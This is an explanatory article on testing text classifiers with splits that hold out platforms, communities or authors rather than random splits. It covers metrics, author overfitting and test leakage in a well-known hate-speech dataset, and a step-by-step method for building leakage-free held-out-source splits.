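# Testing text classifiers on held-out sources: why splitting by platform, community or author gives a better test of generalisation than a random split

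## What a test split estimates

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as abusive or acceptable. Developers usually train one on texts that people have labelled, then test it on other labelled texts that they kept back. A random split shuffles the individual texts and sets a fraction aside for testing, so the same platforms, communities and authors can appear in both training and test data. A held-out-source split puts all the texts from a given source in either the training data or the test data. A source may be a platform, a community, a publisher, a group of authors or an entire dataset. The two splits estimate different quantities, and their results can differ widely for the same kind of classifier.

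### Labelled data and scores

Suppose a company runs discussion forums and wants a classifier that flags abusive comments. Moderators label 10,000 comments "abusive" or "acceptable", and the company divides this labelled dataset into three parts. A learning algorithm adjusts the classifier on the training set, say 6,000 comments, until its output mostly agrees with the moderators' labels. The company then uses the validation set, another 2,000 comments, to compare versions of the classifier and pick a threshold, the score above which it flags a comment. The company uses the last 2,000 comments, the test set, only once, at the end, to estimate how the finished classifier will do on comments that no moderator has read.

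Training and test data are kept separate because a classifier that had memorised its training comments would score perfectly on them and be useless on any others. This is called overfitting, and the user guide of scikit-learn, a standard Python library for machine learning, gives it as the reason for holding out a test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treats this division of the data as the one simple trick that the whole field depends on.

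Suppose the test set contains 200 abusive and 1,800 acceptable comments, and the software flags 250, of which 150 are abusive. It is right on 92.5% of comments, but software that flagged nothing would be right on 90%. Researchers therefore prefer measures calculated for each class separately. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are abusive, here 150 of 250, or 0.60. Recall is the share of abusive comments that the software flagged, here 150 of 200, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67. The same calculation for the class "acceptable" gives 0.96. Macro-F1 is the unweighted mean of F1 over the classes, which is 0.81.

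Macro-F1 can also refer to a second formula, which averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The two formulas give similar results in this example, but *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) cites a proof that they can differ by as much as 0.5, so anyone comparing macro-F1 between papers should check which formula each one used.

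Opitz also examines which measures change when only the class frequencies change. Recall stays the same, but precision and macro-F1 can change a lot. If the example had the same 1,800 acceptable comments but only 20 abusive ones instead of 200, a classifier that performed as well as before on each class would flag 15 abusive comments and the same 100 acceptable ones. Recall would still be 0.75, but precision would fall from 0.60 to 0.13 and macro-F1 from 0.81 to 0.60. The proportion of abusive comments differs between forums, so a lower macro-F1 on a new forum is not by itself evidence that the classifier is worse at telling abusive comments from acceptable ones there.

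AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the chance that the classifier gives a random abusive comment a higher score than a random acceptable one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write it as

AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

where t is the score of a randomly chosen abusive comment and FPR(t), the false positive rate, is the share of acceptable comments that score above t. Both the average and the share stay within a single class, so the number of comments in each class drops out. The threshold drops out too, and that is a limitation: a classifier can rank comments well on a new forum and still flag far too many of them at the threshold its operator chose on the old ones.

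### The assumption behind a random split

All these scores describe the test set, and using them to predict performance on future texts requires an assumption about those texts. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) sets out the textbook assumption that the collected examples are independent draws from a single probability distribution P over texts and labels. The aim is then a low expected error on further draws from P. Shuffling guarantees that the test comments come from the same distribution as the training comments, but it cannot guarantee this for next year's comments.

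When future texts come from P, the random split works very well. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) reports a direct check of this on the task of dividing words into their meaningful parts in 19 languages. The researchers scored four kinds of model on the test part of a random split and then on new random samples. For every model, the two average scores agreed to two decimal places, at 0.80 for the best model and 0.56 for the worst.

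In *Splytters*, Larson and Shah (2026) describe a software library for building alternatives to random splits, which they say are still the default in language research. They write that the known weakness of random splitting is that near-duplicates and other similar texts end up in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by interpolating between training examples. Texts from the same source tend to be similar in this way.

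### Two quantities

To see what each split measures, it helps to write the sources into the formula. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, do so for their benchmark, a collection of ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in realistic ways. They write "domain" where this account uses "source". The overall distribution is a mixture:

P = Σ_d q_d P_d

Here d indexes the sources, P_d is the distribution of texts and labels within source d, and q_d is the proportion of the data from that source. Drawing a comment from P means picking forum d with probability q_d and then picking a comment from that forum.

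Now let R_d(f) be the error rate of classifier f on source d, the probability that f mislabels a text from P_d. A random split estimates

R_mix(f) = Σ_d q_d R_d(f)

for a classifier f whose training data include every source in the sum. This is the error on the same forums, in the same proportions, as in the collection.

The error on a new forum needs one more ingredient, because "a new forum" has no meaning in the formula until one says where new forums come from. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, use a model in two stages, which they credit to earlier work by Baxter. Nature first draws a source from a population of sources, μ, and then draws texts from that source. The training sources are a handful of draws from μ, and the next source is one more. For an ordinary classifier, which works from the text alone, the quantity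 of interest is then

R_new(f) = E_{d∼μ}[R_d(f)]

the average error over sources drawn afresh from the population, none of which supplied training texts. A held-out-source split estimates this. With K sources the usual estimate is the leave-one-source-out average,

(1/K) Σ_k R_k(f_−k)

where f_−k is the classifier trained on every source except k.

R_mix measures f's performance on sources that supplied some of its training texts, while R_new measures it on sources that supplied none. The two also weight sources differently. A forum that supplied half the comments accounts for half of R_mix, but the leave-one-source-out average gives every forum equal weight.

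Geras and Sutton (2013), in *Multiple-source cross-validation*, proved that the two procedures have these different targets. They studied cross-validation, which uses each part of the data once as the test set and averages the results. With random parts, the expected result is the error on one of the training sources. With one source per part, it is the error on a newly drawn source for a classifier trained on K − 1 sources. They then tested both procedures on Amazon product reviews from ten categories, treating each category as a source and using naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, to separate positive reviews from negative ones. The random estimate understated the error on new categories, and the source-wise estimate slightly overstated it. As the training data grew, the source-wise estimate converged on the true error for new categories, while the random estimate converged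 on a value that was too low.

Newer models show the same pattern, most clearly in a medical study whose statistics carry over to text. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) used 103,438 heart recordings from five sources, each a hospital or group of hospitals. They trained four kinds of model, two of them neural networks, on four sources at a time, estimated the AUC by random and by source-wise cross-validation, and compared each estimate with the AUC on the fifth source. Random cross-validation overstated the AUC, averaged over diagnoses, by between 0.04 and 0.11, depending on the model. The source-wise estimates were off by between −0.03 and +0.004 on average. They varied more than the random estimates for three of the four models, because five sources are only five draws from μ, however many recordings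 they contain.

The population μ is an assumption. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that choosing a model by leaving out one source at a time assumes that training and test sources come from the same distribution over sources. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) makes the stronger argument that no method can generalise to every possible unknown distribution, so one must assume something about the new sources. For example, three English-language hobby forums may be a fair sample of such forums, but the error on them is no guide to the error on Portuguese voice-message transcripts.

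### An example with three forums

Return to the company and its 10,000 comments, and suppose they come from three forums. The error rates below are invented.

| Forum | Share of comments (q) | Error with all three forums in training | Error with this forum left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 0.5 | 8% | 20% |
| Football | 0.3 | 10% | 24% |
| Parenting | 0.2 | 15% | 31% |

A random split gives 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 10% error. Leave-one-source-out gives (20 + 24 + 31) / 3 = 25%. The weights account for only 1 point of the 15-point gap, since averaging the first column of errors equally would give 11%. The other 14 points come from leaving the test source's texts out of training. On the gaming forum, for example, "I'm going to destroy you" is mostly banter, but a classifier trained without gaming comments has little basis for recognising that.

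If the company opens a fourth forum, on cookery, 25% is the better forecast of the error there. It is probably a little high, because the final classifier will be trained on three forums and each test classifier was trained on two. It is also rough, because it is based on only three error rates, which range from 20% to 31%.

The two estimates would be nearly equal if the same cues signalled abuse in gaming, football and parenting comments, even if the forums looked quite different. Larson and Shah report a case of this with sentences from SST-2, a standard set of film reviews. One of their splits put mostly short sentences in training and longer ones in the test, with averages of 7.2 and 15.3 words. A second classifier could tell the two parts apart almost perfectly (AUC 0.995), yet the sentiment classifier was as accurate as on a random split. One therefore has to measure whether a difference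 between sources lowers accuracy, because inspecting the texts is not enough to tell.

### New sources and new proportions

Future data may have the same mixture of sources as the collection or come from an entirely new source, but it can also differ from the collection more mildly. Koh and colleagues separate these two kinds of difference by comparing the weights q_d in training and in the test.

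In domain generalisation, the training and test data share no sources, as with the cookery forum, and the usual aim is a low average error on the test data. In subpopulation shift, every test source was present in training and only the proportions change. Suppose the company opens no new forum, but gaming members gradually leave until 70% of comments come from the parenting forum, 20% from football and 10% from gaming. With the classifier unchanged, the error rises from 10% to 0.1 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 15 = 13.3%. The table already gives the error on each forum, so predicting this rise doesn't require a held-out source. No mix of the three forums can raise the error above 15%, the error on the worst forum, so Koh and colleagues usually judge classifiers in this setting by their worst source.

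Their moderation dataset belongs to this second kind. CivilComments contains 448,000 online comments labelled for toxicity, and its "domains" are the demographic groups that the comments mention, some of them rare in the training data. A good score means that the classifier handles comments about each group, including the rare ones, but it is not evidence about a platform from which the dataset has no comments. Koh and colleagues concede that the two kinds are not always clearly distinct, because a test source may appear in training, but very rarely, as when a forum contributes 20 comments out of 10,000.

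Before choosing a split, a developer needs to know whether the classifier will receive texts from new sources. A forum that trains a classifier on its own archive and moderates only itself can get most of what it needs from a random split. A firm that sells a filter to forums whose comments it has never collected needs an estimate of R_new. The answer also depends on what counts as a source. The first forum's classifier will never receive comments from another forum, but it will receive comments from new members every week. If those are the comments its moderators worry about, the test split should hold out authors.

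## How random splits reward recognising the author

A random split can give a high score to a classifier that has mostly learned to recognise the authors in its training data. The best-documented case involves a collection of about 17,000 tweets from 2016. Two published systems scored above 90% F1 on it, and both fell below 50% when other researchers tested them on users absent from training. Recognising authors was only one of several causes of that drop.

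### From a prolific author to a high score

Suppose 1,000 of the company's 10,000 forum comments are abusive, and two members wrote 600 of the abusive ones and almost nothing else. One constantly complains about referees, and the other never uses capital letters. A random split that sets aside a fifth of the comments for testing puts about 480 of the pair's comments in the training set and 120 in the test set.

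The learning algorithm gives weight to any feature that separates the training labels. The word "referee" and the missing capitals occur in 480 of the 800 abusive training comments and very few acceptable ones, so they get a lot of weight. Features like these, which predict the label in the collected data but have no lasting connection with what the label means, are called shortcuts. The random test set can't reveal them, because the same two members wrote 120 of its 200 abusive comments.

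Let s be the pair's share of the abusive comments. Recall on the random test set is then

recall = s · r_pair + (1 − s) · r_rest

where r_pair and r_rest are the shares of abusive comments that the classifier catches among the pair's comments and among everyone else's. If it catches 95% of the pair's and 40% of the rest, recall is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 40 = 73%. For abuse from someone who joins next week, 40% is the better forecast. The developer may also pick the wrong classifier. A version that catches 80% of the pair's abuse and 50% of the rest has a recall of only 68%, so a developer comparing the two on a random validation set would reject it, although it is better on everyone except two people.

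Even authors with few comments often end up in both the training and test sets. If a random fifth of the comments is held out for testing, an author of n comments appears in both sets with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ − 0.2ⁿ, which is 67% for five comments and 99% for twenty. This overlap inflates the test score only if the author is abusive at a noticeably different rate from everyone else. Otherwise, recognising the author doesn't help the classifier predict whether a given comment is abusive.

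An image study isolates the effect better than most text studies can. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) describes a model that identifies the type of script in photographs of old manuscripts. It was right on 97% of pages when training included other pages of the same manuscripts, and on 54% when it did not. The researchers also tested the model on image patches that contained no writing. It named the correct script for 73% of these patches when the manuscript was in the training data, and for 25% when it was not. A blank patch has no script to classify, so the model must have been recognising the manuscript.

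### The Waseem and Hovy tweets

In *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) set out to build a public collection of hateful tweets. Hate is rare on Twitter. A 2018 estimate put abusive tweets at between 0.1% and 3% of the total, so a random sample of 17,000 would contain at most about 500. Waseem and Hovy instead searched by hand for common slurs, noted frequent terms and a few prolific users in the results, and used these to collect 136,052 tweets. They labelled 16,914 of them: 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither. Only nine users wrote the racist tweets.

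The search terms also narrowed the range of topics. One of the 17 terms was "MKR", for the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. Waseem and Hovy trained a logistic regression classifier on short character sequences, and it scored an F1 of about 74% in random ten-fold cross-validation. The name of one contestant, "kat", was among the strongest cues for sexism, and fragments of "islam" and "muslim" dominated the cues for racism. The features also included character sequences from each user's profile description, which can identify the author directly.

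The collection became the most widely used in the field, and the Association for Computational Linguistics gave the paper a Test-of-Time award in 2026 (ACL, 2026). Waseem and Hovy published tweet identifiers instead of texts, so each later team had to download the tweets again, and each found fewer of them as users deleted posts or Twitter suspended accounts.

In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) became suspicious of the Waseem and Hovy tweets because the dataset seemed too easy to classify. They trained the same classifier, FastText, on six datasets and measured how much of the abuse in each contained an openly abusive word. Scores were generally lower where that share was lower, because sarcasm and stereotypes give a classifier few clear cues. Only 44% of the abuse in the Waseem and Hovy tweets was explicit, yet the classifier reached a macro-F1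 of 80.5%. It scored 71.8% on a dataset with 51% explicit abuse and 70.4% on one with 33%.

Subject matter was part of the explanation. Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they were associated with abuse. In a Twitter dataset collected by nearly random sampling, the top ten were almost all slurs and swear words. In the Waseem and Hovy data, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", because many of the sexist tweets were about women commentating on football. Wiegand and colleagues then ran the trained classifier on a random sample of 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of the sample as abusive, but manual inspection found that at most about 5% of the sample was. At most about 25 of the 350 or so flagged tweets were therefore abusive, which puts precision at about 7% at best.

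Removing 25 such topic words from the data cut the cross-validated F1 from 80.5% to 74.7%, and removing the 17 search terms instead cut it to 76.3%. Both drops are lower bounds on the effect of subject matter, because Wiegand and colleagues looked for topic words only among the 100 most predictive words. The same kind of shortcut appeared in two other datasets that researchers had built by searching for likely abuse. In one, "Hollywood" and "CBS" were among the best predictors of abuse, because of the stereotype that Jews control the American media. In the other, common Arabic first names were strong predictors.

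In the copy of the dataset that Wiegand and colleagues used, one account wrote 1,915 of the racist tweets (99%), and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. They point out that two research groups improved their scores in 2018 by giving the classifier information about the author, but tested the idea only on this dataset.

### A classifier that knows two users

Arango, Pérez and Poblete independently reached the same conclusion in 2019 in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*. In their copy of the data, which had 14,949 tweets, one user had written 44% of the sexist tweets and another had written 96% of the racist ones. These shares differ slightly from those Wiegand and colleagues reported because different tweets had disappeared by the time each team downloaded the data.

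Arango and colleagues imagined a classifier that can only recognise these two users. It labels every tweet by the first user "sexist", every tweet by the second "racist", and all others "neither". With 20% sexist and 12% racist tweets, and assuming it never mislabels a tweet by either user, it performs as follows.

| Class | Share of tweets | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist | 20% | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
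| Racist | 12% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Neither | 68% | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The precision for "neither" is 68 / (68 + 11.2 + 0.48), because the classifier also puts the remaining 56% of sexist tweets and 4% of racist tweets into that class. Its accuracy is 88%. Arango and colleagues give 87% for both micro- and macro-averaged F1, but the unweighted mean of the three F1 scores is 84%. Weighting each class by its size gives 87%, as does averaging precision and recall before calculating F1. On any of these measures, the rule does very well for a classifier with no information about hate speech.

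A real classifier sees only the text, so it can recognise the author only if the text contains clues to who wrote it. Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*, using the 9,523 tweets they could still download. They trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to detect hate speech. They then fitted a logistic regression to BERT's internal representation of each tweet to predict which of the ten most frequent authors had written it. The prediction was right 88% of the time, compared with 84% before the hate-speech training and 53% for always guessing the most common author. On Reddit comments by 25 authors, none of whom dominated the data, it was right 40% of the time, compared with 41% before the training and 8% for always guessing the most common author.

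So the author is easy to identify in the Twitter data, and training on hate labels made it slightly easier. This evidence is weaker than it looks because three accounts wrote 97% of the tweets in the ten-author sample. A model that had learned only to distinguish racist tweets from sexist ones could often identify the author. A model may also contain author information without using it to detect hate. The most direct way to check whether it uses that information is to test it on new authors.

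### Copies of the test data in training

Before doing that, Arango and colleagues found that information from the test set had leaked into training in the two systems with the best published results on the Waseem and Hovy tweets. This programming error is separate from the problem of shared authors and more basic, since it would spoil any split.

The first system, by Badjatiya and colleagues (2017), worked in two stages. A neural network learned a numerical representation of each word from the labelled tweets, and a second classifier then used the average of those representations to label a tweet. Badjatiya and colleagues cross-validated only the second stage, so the first had learned from all the tweets and their labels, including those later used as test data. When Arango and colleagues trained both stages on the training data alone, macro-F1 fell from 93.1% to 73.1%, about the score Waseem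 and Hovy had reported for logistic regression.

The second system, by Agrawal and Awekar (2018), leaked test data into training through oversampling, which means repeating examples of a rare class to give that class more weight. Their code put three copies of every hateful tweet into the dataset before splitting it at random, so copies of the same tweet could land in both the training and test parts. Copying the tweets after the split, and only in the training part, reduced macro-F1 from 94.5% to 79.6%.

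Arango and colleagues also calculated what a classifier could gain from the copies alone. If a share p of the data goes to the test set, the chance that a hateful tweet has copies on both sides is

3p(1 − p)² + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p(1 − p)

which is 38% for p = 0.15. They concluded that a program which merely looks for exact copies in the training set would find 38% of the hateful test tweets and average 66% F1. This understates the problem. The 38% applies to any hateful tweet in the collection, most of which have no copy in the test set at all. For a tweet that is already in the test set, the chance that at least one of its two other copies is in training is 1 − p², or 98%. Looking up copies would therefore give an F1 of about 99%, without any model of language.

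It is still fairly common for a random split to put versions of the same post in both training and test sets. *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) examined 262,276 Reddit posts about four mental-health conditions. Of these, 113,081 were copies with a few words replaced or dropped, added to enlarge the smaller classes. In a random split, 50.2% of the test posts had a relative in training, meaning an original, a copy or another copy of the same original. For schizophrenia, where 500 real posts had become 35,000, every test post did. The standard remedy is to search for near-duplicates and delete them, but 30% of the test posts that passed this check still had a relative in training. Boulila and colleagues split the original posts first and kept each copy with its original. They also cite a study of similar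 data in which the same correction lowered macro-F1 from about 0.96 to 0.67.

*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) lists augmenting data before splitting it and ignoring speaker identity as separate pitfalls. The remedy for both is to keep related examples on the same side of the split. A developer can trace augmented copies from the processing code, but tracing authors requires author identifiers, which many published datasets leave out. Boulila and colleagues had none, so they could not check for shared authors. According to *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026), testing on unseen authors is still not done consistently in research on mental-health text.

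### Testing on unseen users

Even with the leaks fixed, the same users appeared in both the training and test sets. Arango and colleagues therefore split the data by user instead of by tweet, in three ways, and averaged the results. They also trained both systems on the full Waseem and Hovy data and tested them on SemEval 2019, a set of 9,000 tweets from a research competition on hate speech against women and immigrants. The table gives macro-F1 in percent and includes two later tests with a modified training set.

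| Training data and test | Classes | Badjatiya and colleagues' system | Agrawal and Awekar's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, random split, with leak | 3 | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Original data, random split, leak removed | 3 | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| Original data, unseen users | 2 | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Original data, tested on SemEval 2019 | 2 | 47.5 | 47.2 |
| Capped and enriched data, unseen users | 2 | 78.4 | 75.8 |
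| Capped and enriched data, tested on SemEval 2019 | 2 | 51.6 | 54.1 |

Both systems did very poorly on unseen users. Flipping a coin for each tweet would have given a macro-F1 of about 49% on those test sets, and flagging nothing would have given about 32%. Agrawal and Awekar's system flagged almost nothing and caught 3.5% of the hateful tweets, while the other system caught 15%. Of the tweets they flagged, 75% and 69% respectively were hateful, compared with an average of about half of all tweets in the test sets. So both systems still had some ability to tell hateful tweets from others, but they flagged far too few.

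Arango and colleagues attribute the drop to "user overfitting", meaning that the systems had learned to identify users instead of hate. One complication is that the leak-free results are for three classes, while the results on unseen users are for two, hateful and not. This difference does not explain the drop, because merging "sexist" and "racist" turns every confusion between them into a correct answer. F1 for the merged class should therefore be no lower than the worse of the two separate scores. On a random split, the two-class macro-F1 would thus have been at least about 74% for the first system and 82% for the second. The drops are then at least 30 and 47 points, slightly more than the table suggests.

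More seriously, the split changed the kind of hate as well as the authors. The account that posted 96% of the racist tweets was in the training set all three times. Its tweets, mostly about Islam, made up 40% to 55% of the hateful training examples, while the hateful test tweets were overwhelmingly sexist. A classifier that had learned a lot about anti-Muslim hate without memorising anyone's style would also have done badly on this test.

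The hateful test tweets also came from very few users. In the third division, the researchers kept only the most prolific sexist user out of the sexist training data, and that one account must have written nearly all of the 1,335 hateful test tweets. In the second division, the second most prolific sexist user wrote roughly two thirds of the hateful test tweets. The three divisions therefore test how the systems handle two or three particular people much more than how they handle new users in general. The proportion of hateful tweets also varied, from 27% to 32% in training and from 33% to 66% in the test sets, which can shift macro-F1 by itself.

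The experiment is good evidence that the random-split scores did not predict performance on other users. It doesn't show how much of the drop came from unfamiliar authors and how much from unfamiliar subjects, because the two nearly always occur together in this dataset. Separating them would require training twice, once with other tweets by the test authors and once without, and testing on the same tweets each time. The subjects, class proportions and amount of training data would also have to stay constant. The Waseem and Hovy data has too few hateful authors for this comparison.

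### Capping tweets per user and adding authors

If a few authors dominate a class, one remedy is to limit how much each can contribute, as Wiegand and colleagues suggest. Arango and colleagues kept at most 250 tweets per user in each class, which left 5,576 tweets, 1,490 of them hateful. They then added 1,430 hateful tweets by other users from a dataset that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017, for a total of 7,006.

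On unseen users in this new collection, macro-F1 rose to 78.4% and 75.8%. On SemEval 2019, F1 for the hateful class rose from 21% to 53% for Badjatiya and colleagues' system and from 22% to 62% for Agrawal and Awekar's, although the training set was less than half the size of the original. Arango and colleagues take this as further evidence that the distribution of users matters.

Those figures overstate the improvement on SemEval. Hateful tweets now made up 42% of the training data instead of 32%, and both systems flagged far more tweets than before. SemEval is itself 42% hateful, so a program that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of 59% for the hateful class. Accuracy fell from 61% to 52% for the first system and from 60% to 56% for the second. A fairer measure is the average of the recall on hateful tweets and the recall on the others, which is 50% for any program that guesses. This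 average went from 54% to 53% for the first system, which flagged more tweets but was no better at telling hateful ones from the rest. The second system did improve modestly, from 53% to 60%.

The scores of 78.4% and 75.8% on unseen users may also overstate how well the classifiers generalise. Arango and colleagues took only hateful tweets from the Davidson dataset, so nearly half of the hateful class came from a source that contributed no acceptable tweets. Davidson and colleagues had found their tweets by searching for words in a hate-speech lexicon, so the tweets have a distinctive vocabulary. A classifier could therefore score well on new users by recognising which dataset a tweet came from. This shortcut would be useless on SemEval, where both systems scored more than 20 points lower. Holding out users could not reveal the shortcut, because the Davidson dataset supplied both training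 and test users.

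## Building a held-out-source split step by step

Holding out authors can still leave texts from the same dataset on both sides of a split, as happened with the capped and enriched tweets. The first decision is therefore which unit to keep entirely on one side. The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the unit to hold out from the way people will use the classifier.
2. Give every text a source identifier, and merge sources that have a common origin.
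3. Map the labels of all sources to one scheme.
4. Find near-copies of the same text in different sources, and authors who write in more than one source.
5. Count the classes in each source, and decide which classes the test can score.
6. Assign whole sources to training, validation and test, and train a new classifier for each assignment, as follows.

```
for each source k:
    test  = all texts from k
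    val   = all texts from one other source
    train = all remaining texts
    delete from train and val: near-copies of test texts, texts by test authors
    delete from train: near-copies of val texts, texts by val authors
    classes = labels that occur in both train and test
    for each setting h:
        fit a new classifier f[h] on train
    best = the h whose f[h] scores highest on val
    score[k] = score of f[best] on test, counting only these classes
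report every score[k], then their mean
```

### Choosing the unit

The unit to hold out should be whatever will be new when the classifier is used. Koh and colleagues held out cameras for a wildlife classifier that ecologists will run on new cameras, and code repositories for an autocomplete tool that programmers will use on new projects. In their comment-moderation data, they kept all comments on the same news article in the same split.

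Sometimes the same source has to be in both the training and test sets. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) distinguish recognising a class in people who are not in the training data from re-identifying a known person. The second task needs new recordings of the same person in the test set. Similarly, a program that attributes anonymous letters to one of twenty suspects has to be tested on new letters by those suspects, because it can't identify a suspect who was held out of training.

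Holding out larger units usually makes the test harder. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts to language models, holding out first single datasets and then whole categories of attack. Accuracy on two datasets of plainly harmful requests was 71% when each was held out alone and 45% when both were held out together. The first figure estimates accuracy on a new dataset of a familiar kind of attack, and the second estimates accuracy on an unfamiliar kind.

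Holding out smaller units, such as authors, may barely change the score. In *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, a classifier scored an F1 of 89.3% on unseen authors, about 0.7 points less than on a random split of the same posts. A developer who holds out authors because they are the easiest unit to separate may see a similarly small drop and wrongly conclude that the classifier will also work on a new platform.

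### Source identifiers, and what published splits separate

Source identifiers are easy to keep when merging datasets but hard to reconstruct afterwards. Boulila and colleagues built their mental-health dataset from five public collections, but the merged file did not record which collection each post came from, so nobody can use it to hold out one of the five. Even collection names would not have been enough to separate the sources, because at least two collections include posts from the same Reddit community, r/SuicideWatch. Fomin had a similar overlap between two sets of attempts to extract a password from a chatbot, and merged them into one source because both used the same instructions to the chatbot.

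Published splits often omit this information. Swelam and colleagues audited all 128 datasets in the UCR archive, the standard benchmark for classifying time series such as sensor readings. For each one, they asked whether the unit a deployed model would face differs between training and test.

| Finding | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Training and test share exact copies | 17 |
| Training and test share a source, with no exact copies | 24 |
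| Not enough information to tell | 65 |
| Different periods of the same ongoing process | 7 |
| Synthetic data, which the audit did not assess for shared sources | 8 |
| Sources separated | 7 |

Some of the 65 unclear cases may be sound splits, but Swelam and colleagues were right not to count missing information as a pass. These are not text datasets, so the proportions may differ for text. The audit does show that a benchmark can be used for years without anyone being able to tell whether its scores estimate R_mix or R_new.

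Datasets often omit author identifiers to protect privacy. An identifier links all of a person's posts, so in a mental-health collection one recognisable post can expose everything else the person wrote. Replacing user names with a standard hash, a fixed scrambled code for each name, gives little protection, because anyone can hash a list of known user names and look for matches. Random numbers prevent that lookup but still link the posts. It is safer for the publisher, who has the names, to divide the authors into five folds and release only the fold number of each text. Other researchers can then test on unseen authors without learning which posts share an author.

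A developer without identifiers or fold numbers can hold out a larger unit, such as a whole platform. This also separates most authors, but the remaining overlap is unknown, and the developer should say so, as Boulila and colleagues did.

### Finding near-copies

The simplest check for duplicates converts every text to lower case, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and looks for exact matches. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) applied it to two collections of purchase records, in which organisations often buy the same item again, and reports that about 61% of test rows in a random split repeated the text of a training row.

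Comparing record numbers can miss duplicates between the training and test sets, so the texts themselves need to be compared. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), 31.4% of the rows in a benchmark of mathematical problems had the same problem text as a training row but a new identifier. *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting* (2026) found that 134 of the 1,000 test dialogues in DailyDialog were exact copies of training dialogues, but found only one copy in the test sets of three other dialogue collections combined.

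To find copies with small changes, developers usually break each text into overlapping runs of words, called shingles. If A and B are the sets of shingles in two texts, their Jaccard similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Boulila and colleagues used runs of five words, called shingles, and flagged pairs of texts with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8. This measure misses a short text quoted inside a long one. If a comment with 100 shingles appears in full in a post with 1,000, their Jaccard similarity is 0.1. Containment, |A ∩ B| / |A|, is 1 for the same pair, where A is the set of shingles in the comment and B is the set in the post.

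*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports duplicates that survived deduplication in a collection of Polish texts from before 1918. Of 2,944 held-out documents, 51 still had at least 90% of their shingles somewhere in the training data. Most were newspaper issues that libraries had catalogued twice, with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.75, just below the deduplication threshold. The researchers moved every held-out document with a containment of 0.5 or more back to training and repeated the check, which found no more after three rounds. In a held-out-source split, moving single texts into training would break up the source, so it is better to delete the training copy.

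Neither measure catches paraphrases, such as when two collections reword the same attack template and share few exact phrases. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026), which covers attacks on language models, therefore adds a second check. It represents each prompt as a vector that captures its meaning and records how close the nearest training prompt is. Boulila and colleagues ran a similar check after putting all copies of each post on the same side of the split. It flagged 174 of 22,380 test posts, including 94 that the shingle check had missed. Macro-F1 stayed at 0.84 after they removed everything that either check flagged, so the leftover copies had not noticeably affected the score.

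A standard summary is the leakage rate, which *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) defines for photographs of computer hardware:

L = (test items with a near-copy in training) / (all test items)

It was 0.75 for a random split of those photographs and 0 for a split that kept near-copies together. The effect on accuracy also depends on how much better the classifier does on copied items. If its accuracy is a_copy on those and a_rest on the others, the copies raise overall accuracy above a_rest by L × (a_copy − a_rest). In a crop-recognition dataset that Swelam and colleagues checked, L was 16.4% and the two accuracies were 99.2% and 72.2%, so copies added 4.4 percentage points. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, nearly a third of the rows were repeated problems, but removing them lowered the detection score only from 0.961 to 0.955.

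Some duplicates across sources are normal. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless, such as common instructions and email headers. A new forum will also contain comments like "thanks, that worked", and removing them all from the test set would make the test unrealistically hard. This is another reason to delete duplicates from the training set and leave the test source intact. Developers may also want to exempt very short comments from the duplicate check.

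### Authors who write in two communities

Some units are nested. Every thread belongs to one forum, so holding out a forum also holds out its threads. Authors are not nested within forums, because the same person may post in both the gaming forum and the football forum.

One solution is to treat linked sources as one. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) does this with near-copies. If A matches B and B matches C, it puts all three in the same group, even if A and C look different. When the links are shared authors, one member active in gaming and football joins those two forums, and another active in football and parenting adds a third. A few such people can link the whole collection into a single source, and no split can then keep both forums and authors whole without discarding some texts.

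Developers usually compromise by holding out the unit that matters most and deleting the overlap from training. If that unit is the forum, they remove from the training set any comments that members of the test forums wrote elsewhere. This removes little data if few people post in several forums. If many do, developers can keep those comments in training and report two scores, one for test authors who also appear in training and one for those who don't.

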